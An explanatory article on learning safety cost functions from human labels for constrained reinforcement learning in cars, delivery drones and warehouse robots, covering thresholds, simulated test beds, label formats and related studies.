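# Learning safety cost functions from human feedback for robots and autonomous vehicles

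## What a safety cost function is and why one would learn it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. At each step the machine observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend reinforcement learning for problems where judging behaviour is easier than producing good behaviour, and give self-driving cars and surgical robots as examples.

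A safety cost function assigns each state and action a number that measures how unsafe it is. This number is separate from the reward, which describes the task, and it represents what the machine must avoid while doing that task. In the simplest and most common version, the cost is 1 when the machine does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An engineer can write the cost function by hand as a formula. When nobody knows how to write the formula, a program can fit the function to the judgements of people who watch the machine and label its unsafe behaviour.

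### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward and $c(s,a)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi$ for the policy. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

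The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. Values below 1 make later steps count for less, but many experiments set $\gamma$ to 1 and add up the costs over the whole episode. The threshold $d$ is the highest total cost the policy may incur on average. A machine can have several costs, each with its own threshold, though most experiments on learned costs use a single cost.

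Because the constraint limits only the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still have some trips with a very high cost. Suppose the threshold is 25 and a policy drives ten trips, nine with no cost and one with a cost of 200. The average is 20, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though one trip's cost was eight times the threshold. The plain average remains the usual choice, but Ray and colleagues list stricter variants, including a limit on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some level and a limit on the average cost of the worst few runs.

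### Why the cost stands apart from the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the machine misbehaves is an alternative to a separate safety cost, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a car loses one point for every second of travel, and cutting in close ahead of another vehicle saves it 20 seconds. With a penalty of 15 points, cutting in still raises the car's total reward. A penalty of 25 points prevents this, but not when the car is behind a slow lorry and the same manoeuvre saves 40 seconds. A penalty of 1,000 points can discourage the car from driving at all. If a parked car loses only 300 points before the episode ends, staying parked is better than any drive with an even chance of one penalty, which loses at least 500 points on average. Early in training, almost every drive carries that much risk.

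Ray and colleagues state that no one can work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. They add that a penalty that produces safe behaviour by the end of training doesn't guarantee it during training, which matters when training takes place on a real road. OpenAI's announcement of their paper, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the alternative with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. PPO-Lagrangian, the training method used in most work on learned costs, does roughly this.

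Another reason to learn a safety cost is that it may be reusable across tasks, as Ray and colleagues conjectured. A reward for assembling one product is of little help in assembling another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence for this. In a driving simulation, preferences learned as constraints transferred better to new driving scenarios than preferences written into the reward. The study used one simulator and a simple linear model, so the finding is encouraging but not conclusive.

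Separating task reward from safety cost still assumes that people's preferences can be divided that way. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that real preferences reflect an unknown mixture of several aims, and that methods which learn a constraint presuppose that someone has already separated task from safety. The objection is reasonable when evaluators only say which of two runs they liked better, since a person may prefer a run because it was quick. It is weaker when the reward is easy to write down, such as travel time, and evaluators answer only the question "was this unsafe?".

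### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint sets the threshold at zero. Each step costs either 0 or 1, so the average can be zero only if the policy never does the unsafe thing. If a car comes too close to another car in one step of a 100-step drive, its total cost is 1 and it has broken the constraint. Researchers then usually report the violation rate, which is the share of steps in the episode that are unsafe. In this example it is 1%.

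He, Zhao and Liu report that, in practice, constrained methods fail to reach zero violations even when the limit is zero. Their tool, AutoCost, searches for cost functions that are easier to train against. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, treat all methods with a violation rate below 1% as equally safe. That threshold is reasonable for ranking algorithms, but for a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, a 1% rate would mean an unsafe moment every ten seconds on average.

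A soft constraint sets the threshold above zero. Ray and colleagues used 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows one unsafe step in forty on average. Three episodes with costs of 10, 20 and 45 average 25 and so satisfy the constraint, even though the third is well over the threshold. A soft constraint is reasonable for abrupt braking, which passengers will tolerate occasionally, but makes very little sense for hitting pedestrians.

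Researchers choose the threshold themselves, and their choices vary. For the task of steering a robot to a goal past obstacles, Chirra and colleagues set it at 40, while Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set it at 20. A policy that passes at 40 may therefore fail at 20.

The methods also differ in how much of the constraint they take as given. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), by Chirra and colleagues, learns the cost, but the designer must supply the threshold. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) assume that neither is known. An evaluator accepts or rejects whole trajectories, and the designer chooses only how often the policy should produce acceptable ones, which is 90% of the time in their main experiments. In Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), Li and colleagues build the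 unknown threshold into the learned cost, so the limit becomes zero. This does not make the constraint a hard one, because the learned cost can be negative and zero is only the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable trajectories.

### Why learn the cost

The first reason to learn a cost function is that nobody can list everything a car should not do. Chirra and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward is based on the time it takes to reach its destination, which is easy to write. The matching cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every other kind of bad driving, including kinds the engineers have not thought of. Omissions are dangerous because the policy is trained to save time, and it can do so without penalty through any unsafe behaviour the cost function leaves out.

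Context makes the list harder still. Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane. The time it spends outside the lane is easy to measure but hard to turn into a cost, because the same swerve is acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole or an animal and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, or in bad weather. Any fixed cost per second outside the lane gets one of these cases wrong. Yet a person watching the drive can often tell immediately whether it was acceptable. People also disagree, for example about the uncomfortable manoeuvres that Li and colleagues mention, which are a matter of taste as well as danger.

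The remaining reason to learn a cost function is to save computation. Even a complete cost function would have to check every neighbouring vehicle and pedestrian at every step, and Chirra and colleagues argue that this can be prohibitively slow in a detailed simulator. A slow but accurate program could instead evaluate a selection of trajectories, and a small neural network trained on those evaluations could estimate the cost everywhere else. This use involves no human judgement. The argument is reasonable, but the true costs in their experiments take only a few lines of arithmetic to compute, so their results do not test it.

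Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning does not solve the design problem, because a designer who would have got the reward wrong will now get the cost wrong. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs. This answers the objection to hand-written formulas, but a learned cost can be no better than its labels where people miss dangerous behaviour, fail to recognise it or label it inconsistently.

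### The working loop

Most of the methods repeat the same cycle. The current policy drives or walks for a number of episodes, and the program records the trajectories. The program selects some of them for an evaluator to judge between rounds of training, since the machine may have to act in real time and cannot wait for an answer. It adds the new judgements to the earlier ones and fits the cost function to the full set. It then uses the learned cost to score the new trajectories, including those the evaluator never saw, and updates the policy to increase reward while keeping the learned cost under the threshold. The improved policy reaches situations that the previous one did not, where the learned cost may be badly wrong, so the cycle repeats with new trajectories. Li and colleagues instead fit a first version of the cost to judgements gathered in advance and ask for only small batches during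 training.

### The test beds

The same few simulated environments recur throughout this research. The most widely used is Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. Its robots include Point, the simplest, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box to them, press the right buttons or travel around a circle. It has to avoid circular danger zones marked on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In the obstacle tasks inherited from Safety Gym, the layout changes at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

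The locomotion tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and mostly involve simple jointed bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Some tasks limit the body's speed and others limit its position. The table lists the versions Chirra and colleagues used.

| Task | What earns reward | When a step costs 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (Point, Car) | travelling around a circle | the robot is 0.7 or more from the centre line, to either side | 0 |
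| Goal (Point, Car) | reaching goal areas quickly | the robot collides with an obstacle | 40 |
| Push (Point, Car) | pushing a block to the goal | the robot collides with an obstacle | 35 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | moving forward | speed exceeds half the maximum reached by a policy trained without constraints | 0 |
| Blocked Swimmer | moving to the right | the body passes 0.5 on the horizontal axis | 0 |
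| Biased Pendulum | balancing a pole on a cart, with more reward towards the left | the cart is at −0.015 or further left | 0 |

In several of these tasks, the reward encourages the machine to move towards the forbidden region. In Biased Pendulum, full reward begins at −0.01, so the cart can have full reward and no cost only in a strip 0.005 wide. The conflict also appears in the speed-limited tasks, where Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO, the same algorithm without the constraint, but earned 45% less reward.

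Driver is a small highway simulator that Chirra and colleagues adopted from earlier work, including that of Lindner and colleagues. Four numbers describe each vehicle: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The simulator treats vehicles as points and does not model tyres, suspension or weight transfer. The policy controls one car's steering and acceleration, receives the four numbers for every vehicle, and earns reward for progress along the road. The other vehicles follow fixed paths with a little random noise. One scenario has a blocked road and another has a lane change. Chirra and colleagues added a third, in which the car uses the oncoming lane to overtake a slower one. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

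Driver's reward already contains penalties, including 100 points for a collision, yet a policy trained on that reward alone committed far more violations than one trained with a separate cost. This comparison does not cleanly show that penalties in the reward fall short, because the hand-written cost also covers speeding and driving too close to other cars, which the reward does not penalise.

All of these test beds are simple simulations. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by real safety problems in robotics, but not exact simulations of them. Ji and colleagues warn that results may transfer poorly to complex real applications, and that their constraints leave out considerations specific to working alongside people. Driver has no pedestrians, junctions or faulty sensors. In every test bed, somebody has already written down the true cost, usually in a line or two,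 so a scripted evaluator can produce thousands of labels without a person watching any runs.

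## Deciding what counts as unsafe for a car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot

Somebody has to decide what "unsafe" means before anyone can label it. In the highway simulator Driver, for example, the cost function fits in a few lines, though it covers more kinds of bad behaviour than the single rules in most of the other test beds.

### Driver's hand-written cost

In the version that Chirra and colleagues use, the car incurs cost when it leaves the road, drives backward, exceeds a speed limit or comes too close to another vehicle. Closeness is the only one of these that needs a formula. Write $d_x$ for the distance to the other vehicle across the road and $d_y$ for the distance along it. The car is too close when

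$$e^{-b(c_1 d_x^2 + c_2 d_y^2) + ba} \ge 0.4, \qquad a = 0.01,\; b = 30,\; c_1 = 10,\; c_2 = 2 .$$

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides removes the exponential, and $\ln 0.4$ is about −0.916. Dividing by −30 reverses the inequality and leaves

$$10\,d_x^2 + 2\,d_y^2 \;\le\; 0.01 + \frac{0.916}{30} \;\approx\; 0.0405 .$$

This is an ellipse that extends $\sqrt{0.0405/10} \approx 0.064$ to either side (at $d_y = 0$) and $\sqrt{0.0405/2} \approx 0.142$ ahead and behind (at $d_x = 0$), in simulator units where the car's top speed is 1. A vehicle 0.10 ahead and 0.04 to the side is inside the ellipse, because 0.016 + 0.020 = 0.036, which is below the 0.0405 limit. If it moves to 0.05 to the side, the sum rises to 0.045 and the cost is zero.

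The shape is sensible, since cars need more room ahead than beside them. But the formula contains no speeds, so two cars 0.15 apart in the same lane incur no closeness cost whether they are moving apart or heading for each other. This matters most in the overtaking scenario, where a policy can pull out into a gap that is far too short and incur no closeness cost until the oncoming car is 0.142 away. The policy also incurs the cost when another driver causes the closeness, for example by cutting in.

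Driver's cost function has no term for aggressive lane changes or risky overtakes. It penalizes them only if they result in speeding, getting too close to another vehicle, or leaving the road. It also doesn't account for reasons, so a car that leaves the road to avoid a crash incurs the same cost as one that drifts off it.

This limits what experiments in Driver can show. A learned cost that matches the scripted labels perfectly has recovered an ellipse and three simple checks. Since none of the labels specifically identify reckless overtaking, the cost has not learned to recognise it.

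### Severity, limits and history

Driver's formula produces a graded value that rises from 0.4 at the edge of the ellipse to 1.35 where the two cars coincide, but Chirra and colleagues deliberately reduce it to a yes-or-no answer. They argue that people find a yes-or-no answer more natural than a number and are less consistent when they give numbers.

With a single yes-or-no cost, the total doesn't reflect how serious each violation was. Twenty steps slightly over the speed limit cost 20, and so do twenty steps almost touching another car. A graded cost can distinguish the two runs, but then somebody has to decide how much mild speeding is as bad as one near miss, which is as awkward as setting a penalty in the reward. Giving each hazard its own yes-or-no cost and threshold avoids this problem, but evaluators then have more questions to answer.

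In TraCeS, Low and colleagues derive a graded cost from yes-or-no labels. A step's cost is higher the more it lowers the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. The cost therefore measures how strongly a step predicts rejection rather than how much harm it does, since a fatal crash and a rude lane change can both be labeled "no".

The threshold is also hard to choose when the cost is learned from people's verdicts on whole drives, because those verdicts do not fix the cost's scale. Chirra and colleagues take the threshold as known, arguing that it usually represents a limit somebody has already set, but this works better when the cost counts something familiar, such as collisions. Suppose a passenger accepts drives with two seconds outside the lane and rejects drives with five. A cost of 1 per second with a limit of 3 fits those verdicts, and so does a cost of 10 per second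 with a limit of 30. A designer therefore needs to know the scale of the learned cost before choosing a sensible limit. TraCeS avoids this problem by requiring a given share of drives to be acceptable.

Most methods also assume that safety can be judged from a single state and action. This assumption can fail when a car leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. Just after passing the pothole, the car is still partly outside its lane with a clear road ahead. If the state leaves out the road behind the car, this moment looks the same as careless drifting. The cost in TraCeS depends on a running summary of the drive so far, so in principle it can differ between the two cases. Low and colleagues also give this summary to the policy, which would otherwise lack information that the cost depends on.

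TraCeS also assumes that once a run has become unacceptable, nothing later can make it acceptable. This is right for a collision but doubtful for the pothole, because someone who rejects the first second of a swerve may change their mind when they see the pothole. Asking for the verdict only at the end of the manoeuvre would reduce the problem.

### What a rule can capture

The division between measurable hazards and matters of judgement differs from machine to machine. The table gives typical examples.

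| Machine | A written rule can capture | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Car | leaving the road, speeding, driving the wrong way, too short a gap | whether a swerve had a good reason; whether an overtake was reckless |
| Delivery drone | distance to obstacles, edge of the permitted area, battery reserve | where to put a package down; how fast to fly near people |
| Warehouse robot | contact with people or shelving, speed in shared aisles | how early to give way; what to do at a blind corner |

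Some entries in the middle column are less simple than they look. For example, the battery reserve rule sets a single number, but the right number depends on wind and distance. An engineer can still work it out from physics and test data, and a bystander's opinion adds little.

### Cars

Hand-written safety costs for driving have become more realistic but no closer to human judgement. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) replaced invented traffic with scenarios from two large collections of recorded driving. The training scenarios sampled from Waymo's collection average about 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians each. Coded checks still identify violations such as leaving the drivable area.

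In *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain why coded checks fail in emergencies. A common automatic score heavily penalises leaving the road, but a car might reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an accident. Time to collision is hard to measure when the obstacle is a flock of birds, and comfort should matter less when the car has to dodge a falling scooter.

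Waymo's dataset contains 4,021 20-second segments of real driving, chosen because they show rare events that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For each rated segment, trained raters pick the moment when the vehicle has to make a decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, software narrows these to about a dozen, and the raters choose three and score them from 0 to 10. Waymo released the ratings for the 479 validation segments, which cover roughly 1,400 paths.

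These ratings are the closest thing in public driving data to human judgements of rare and dangerous situations, but they don't measure safety alone. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Taken literally, these rules give a path with one safety violation a score of 8, the same as a safe path with both unnecessary braking and inefficient progress. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, which makes such ties less likely but doesn't rule them out. Fitting a safety cost to this dataset would therefore require the separate verdict on safety, because the total score doesn't reliably distinguish unsafe paths from inefficient ones.

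Waymo's method of scoring new driving models against these ratings adds further imprecision. A model's planned path receives a rated path's full rating if the two are close enough. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, this means within 4 metres along the road after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. A plan that ends seven metres past the point where the top-rated path stopped for a pedestrian could therefore receive that path's full rating. A plan far from all three rated paths gets a 4, even if the raters would have rated it higher.

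Developers can still use the ratings to train a policy. Poutine, the highest-scoring method that Xu and colleagues describe, used the rating-based score as its reward. But this kind of reward mixes safety with efficiency.

Human takeovers have also been used to train a real road vehicle. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a person took control whenever the car drove badly. Takeovers were frequent at first, but after 80,000 steps the car completed its route without one. It then drove a second route, which included passing a stationary vehicle. A takeover reflects a person's judgement under real driving conditions, unlike a label given in a simulator. But it also depends on how nervous the driver is, and two routes are a small test.

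### Delivery drones

Chirra and colleagues name delivery drones as a possible use of their method but do not test one. Other published work on drones mostly relies on written costs. *Hallucination-Aware Generative Pretrained Transformer for Cooperative Aerial Mobility Control* (2025) treats drone logistics as a constrained problem, with a cost function for each of four requirements: preserving the battery, sharing out sectors evenly, avoiding repeat visits to customers and keeping routes efficient. Only the battery requirement has much to do with danger. The mathematics works for any quantity that somebody wants to limit, so a paper that uses the word "cost" is not necessarily about safety.

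Rules work well for collisions, which two 2026 projects defined without needing anyone's opinion. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Crazyflie drone to reach changing hover targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. The baseline policy received a penalty for entering the safety margin around an obstacle and for being on course to enter it within half a second. This forecast supplies the information about motion that Driver's ellipse lacks. The baseline still gave up safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The paper's method, which has no penalty to tune, kept violations low throughout training. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which several drones carry one load, computes a safety value between −1 and 1 for each drone and keeps it separate from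 the reward.

Safety is harder to judge for a drone flying over a city. *SafeSpect* (2025), a study of displays for drone pilots, cites research that lists weather, airspace, payload, time of flight and landing zone among the factors that affect safety. *Autonomous Aerial Delivery Vehicles, a Survey of Techniques* (2021) adds the risk to crewed aircraft. Many of these factors can be measured separately, but it takes judgement to decide how they combine, such as whether a gusty afternoon and a heavy parcel make a particular garden a bad place to land.

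Human judgement of delivery drones has come closest to being tested in the choice of landing zones. In *See&Say* (2026), software ranked possible drop zones in three scenes according to written preferences, such as "away from activity" or "furthest from all detected people". Two reviewers then scored each result from 1 to 3 for how well it matched the preference. These scores don't measure whether the zone was safe, and some of the preferences, such as "top-right corner of the scene", had nothing to do with safety.

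*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to a drone that learns safety from people. A person watches a quadcopter's trajectories, possibly in simulation, and stops any that become unsafe. The program stores the state at each stop and flags a new state as suspect if it is within a certain distance of any stored one. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets that distance so that, on average, the warning misses no more than a chosen share of future unsafe runs, such as one in ten. The method can work with as few as about 25 unsafe examples.

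Feldman and colleagues used the result to issue warnings and to switch a conventional controller to a backup mode before it entered the suspect region. They tested the controller in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks. The suspect region amounts to a yes-or-no cost learned from a human, and the real flights make this stronger evidence than most simulated results. However, the guarantee covers missed dangers and does not limit false alarms. It also applies only to the policy that the person watched, so a policy that changes during training would need new labels. The tasks involved navigating a test space and did not include deliveries.

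*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) uses a formula to define danger and learns how a drone should respond to it. A person flies the drone with a hand controller that pushes back near obstacles, and the program learns from demonstrations how strongly each operator wants it to push. The tests on a real drone were only a qualitative demonstration.

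Low and colleagues include a simulated drone that has to fly down an avenue without crossing its boundaries. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which trains a policy from safety labels without fitting a cost, also includes a simulated drone. A script produced the drone labels in both studies. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a delivery drone against a safety cost fitted to human safety labels.

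### Warehouse robots

The same gap exists for warehouse robots, the other use that Chirra and colleagues mention without testing. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) used learned control barrier functions, which tell a controller how to stay within a set of safe states, and its robots avoided obstacles and pedestrians at various speeds. Avoiding contact is a clear enough goal that it needs no evaluator. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) did use human judgement, again in the form of takeovers, to train robots within 15 minutes to navigate safely and follow a person. However, it produced only a policy, without a separate cost that another robot could reuse.

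The best evidence that people's judgements add something to a collision rule comes from a study of an indoor delivery robot. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) studied a 65-centimetre-wide robot that travels down apartment hallways at 0.4 metres per second, well below walking pace. In a pilot study with ten people, they varied the distance at which the robot reacted to someone walking towards it. At 2 and 4 metres, its abrupt avoidance made participants feel less safe. At 6 metres, participants found the robot uncomfortably close, and at 10 metres some found its movement confusing.

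The researchers settled on 8 metres and ran a larger study with 42 participants. In a straight hallway, people rated a robot that moved aside 8 metres ahead as safer than one that slowed, stopped or swerved at close range. At blind corners, no behaviour did significantly better, and preferences varied widely. A learned cost function would therefore have a clear pattern to fit in the hallway, but at corners it would average conflicting preferences.

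Shiba and colleagues then wrote their finding into a route planner as a formula instead of learning a cost from data. The planner adds the term $0.5 - 0.5\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ when a person is within 8 metres, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of the preferred lane and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction of travel. When $\mathbf{v}$ has its full length of 1, the term is 0 if the robot follows the lane and 1 if it goes the opposite way. An engineer can write one simple regularity in human preferences as a formula that is easy to inspect, but fitting a neural network makes more sense when there are too many regularities to write out.

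Ratings of warehouse robots exist, but they don't measure safety. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) used 2,964 ratings from 60 people who followed a robot through a virtual-reality warehouse. They modelled ratings of how competent the robot seemed and how clear its intentions were, but a robot can do well on both and still move too fast. To simplify the model, they also removed the information about other pedestrians and the map of obstacles, which a safety cost would almost certainly need. Finally, they converted the five-point ratings to yes-or-no labels by counting 1 to 3 as low, including the neutral 3. In a safety study, counting neutral ratings as low could by itself determine how cautious the robot becomes.

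### Perceived and objective safety

For all three machines, objective safety concerns how likely harm is and how bad it would be, while perceived safety concerns how dangerous the behaviour looks or feels to someone. A slow robot that swerves at 2 metres may never hit anyone and still frighten people. It is worse when people feel safe around a machine that is dangerous. In *Towards Affective Drone Swarms* (2018), people who watched clips of drones explained their safety ratings mostly by whether the drones seemed under control, how big they were or whether they looked like toys. One person gave the top rating because the drones were small and looked harmless, although another pointed out that these toys have blades.

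Perceived risk is regular enough to predict. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), He, Li and colleagues showed 2,164 people short videos of scripted motorway encounters and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each clip. They used the 141,628 ratings to reconstruct how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, taking the typical shape of the curve from a separate driving-simulator study in which people rated risk continuously.

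They then trained a neural network to predict these curves from the motion of the vehicles. Its average error on events it had not seen was 0.51 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Two hand-designed formulas, refitted to the same data, had errors of 1.62 and 2.12. One comes from *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), which bases risk on how hard a collision would be to avoid. The other, the driver's risk field, combines the probability of an event with its consequences. The comparison supports learning a risk function over designing one by hand, at least for perceived risk in scripted motorway events. It somewhat favors the network, because the curves used as the right answers were themselves estimates.

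The study's ratings also differ from what a safety constraint measures. A constraint adds up cost over time, whereas He and colleagues asked people to rate the worst moment. Two of their clips had similar peak ratings, 5.41 and 5.11. In the first, the car followed another closely throughout, and the average risk was also 5.41. In the second, a car ahead braked and the danger soon passed, so the average was 2.78. A cost function fitted to the peak ratings alone would not reflect that the first clip's total cost should be about twice the second's.

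History also mattered. At a medium level of risk, cues about imminent conflict, such as closing speed, accounted for 58% of the network's prediction while risk was rising and 43% while it was steady. These figures describe the network and only indirectly the people, but they give some support to a cost that depends on more than the current state.

Averages also hide differences between people. Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception*, argue that no single existing measure of driving risk describes how drivers differ, and propose a model with four adjustable parameters for each driver. Individual tuning suits passenger comfort but is a poor way to decide how close a car may pass to a cyclist, because the cyclist has no say in the passenger's settings.

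A sensible design uses two kinds of cost. Engineers can write costs for contact, speed and battery reserve from physics and accident data, and set strict thresholds for them. They can learn a separate cost for startling or unjustified behaviour from people's judgements, and give it a looser threshold. The constrained problem already allows several costs. Evaluators need a precise question, however, because "was this dangerous?" and "did this make you uncomfortable?" will produce different labels.

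### Rules that apply whatever the machine learns

Standards and regulations set some limits that evaluators cannot change. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, covers robots and the work cells around them. A separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless trucks in warehouses. For cars, United Nations Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping sets minimum following distances, including about 27 metres at 60 km/h. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules require a small drone to stay within sight of its operator unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. The European Union generally requires such flights to have an authorisation based on a risk assessment.

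A learned cost cannot relax any of these rules. Even if every evaluator accepts a 15-metre gap at 60 km/h, a car covered by Regulation No. 157 must still keep 27 metres. Keeping that distance on average is not enough. Designers therefore need to enforce such rules at every step, outside the learned cost.

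## Choosing the form of human feedback

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, sort human feedback for driving into evaluation, intervention and demonstration. Evaluators only have to recognise unsafe behaviour. Intervening also requires quick reactions, and demonstrating requires the skill to do the whole task safely. But evaluation alone prevents no accidents, because people judge the machine's behaviour afterwards and nothing safeguards it while it explores. This is a serious problem on public roads, though it hardly matters in a simulator.

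### Labels on states, segments and trajectories

In RLSF, the evaluator first watches a whole trajectory, which the program then cuts into consecutive segments of equal length. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if the machine enters an unsafe state at any point in it, and safe otherwise. A 20-step segment therefore gets the same unsafe label whether the vehicle is too close to another car for one step or for all 20.

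Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule for consistency. If evaluators had to weigh the number of unsafe moments or go by their overall impression, two people could agree about every moment in a clip and still label it differently. Evaluators give yes-or-no answers between training rounds for the same reason. The argument is sensible for human evaluators, but the experiments do not test it, because the labels came from a script, which would be consistent under any rule.

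Labeling a segment "safe" means that every state in it was safe, whereas labeling it "unsafe" means only that at least one state was unsafe. For a 20-step segment, an "unsafe" label is consistent with more than a million patterns of safe and unsafe steps ($2^{20}-1$). The fitting method has to infer which steps were unsafe, mostly from which states also appear in safe segments. Labeling each state separately removes this ambiguity, but a 100-step drive then requires 100 labels instead of five.

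Labels on long segments carry little information when the policy is bad, because nearly every segment contains an unsafe step. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. A segment of $k$ steps is then safe with probability $0.9^k$, which is 35% for 10 steps, 0.5% for 50 and 0.003% for 100. Unsafe steps usually come in clusters, so real figures would be less extreme, but the problem remains. If every label is "unsafe", a cost function that assigns a cost of 1 to every state fits the data perfectly. Training on that function doesn't steer the policy towards safer behaviour, so the policy may never produce the safe segments needed to learn a better cost function.

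In Driver, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have received the same label, so Chirra and colleagues used one-step segments. They did the same in the Goal and Push tasks, where the robot touches small obstacles only briefly and a long segment would hide the contact. In the other tasks, one label covered the whole episode. The tasks that most resemble real driving and warehouse work therefore needed a label on every step, and Chirra and colleagues list the expense of such labels as a limitation of their method, RLSF. RLSF keeps the segment length fixed throughout training, but a designer could instead start with short segments and lengthen them once the policy behaves safely some of the time.

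A label on a whole trajectory can mean two things. Under the RLSF rule, a trajectory is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. In TraCeS, the evaluator accepts or rejects the trajectory as a whole and can overlook a brief lapse. The RLSF rule suits a hard constraint but works badly for a soft one. A policy that is allowed 40 unsafe steps per episode will have some in nearly every episode, so nearly every label will be "unsafe" even when the policy meets its limit.

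Labelling single states is worth the effort for brief, distinct hazards, such as clipping a shelf. Segments of a few seconds suit manoeuvres such as a lane change, which a person can't judge from one frame. Whole-trajectory labels make sense when runs are short and the policy already produces both good and bad ones.

### Comparisons

In a comparison, the evaluator watches two trajectories and picks the safer one. Comparisons suit qualities that people can rank but cannot easily set a limit on, such as how harshly a car brakes. They also capture severity, since an evaluator who would label both a near miss and a collision "unsafe" can still prefer the near miss. They work even when the early policy is always unsafe, because some crashes are worse than others.

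The drawback of comparisons is that the evaluator must watch two runs to give one answer, and that answer does not show where the limit between safe and unsafe behavior lies. Someone who prefers the first run may consider both unsafe or both acceptable. For this reason, Li and colleagues combine comparisons with safe/unsafe labels in PbCRL.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about a reward function than corrections or emergency stops do. A correction ranks only trajectories that begin in the same state, and an emergency stop ranks a trajectory only against its own opening part. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, so it can rule out reward functions that the other forms cannot. The same reasoning applies to a cost, which can be treated as a reward with its sign reversed.

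This result has limited use for a designer. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it considers everything that each form could reveal if a person answered every possible question, which no one has time to do. The proof also treats a stop only as a preference for the shorter run, whereas a person who hits the stop button usually means that the machine's behaviour is unacceptable. That absolute judgement is valuable for learning a safety constraint.

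### Stops and blocked actions

A person who stops a machine to prevent an accident also produces safety labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, because they are not enough to learn a reward on their own. A robot could avoid every stop by never moving. This is less of a problem for learning a safety cost, because the separate task reward already gives the robot a reason to move.

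In an early example, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) placed a person between a game-playing program and an Atari game. The person saw each action before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. Two of the researchers did this for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their recorded decisions to block or allow each action, and it then supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The Blocker was in effect a learned yes-or-no safety cost, though it vetoed individual actions instead of limiting an average cost.

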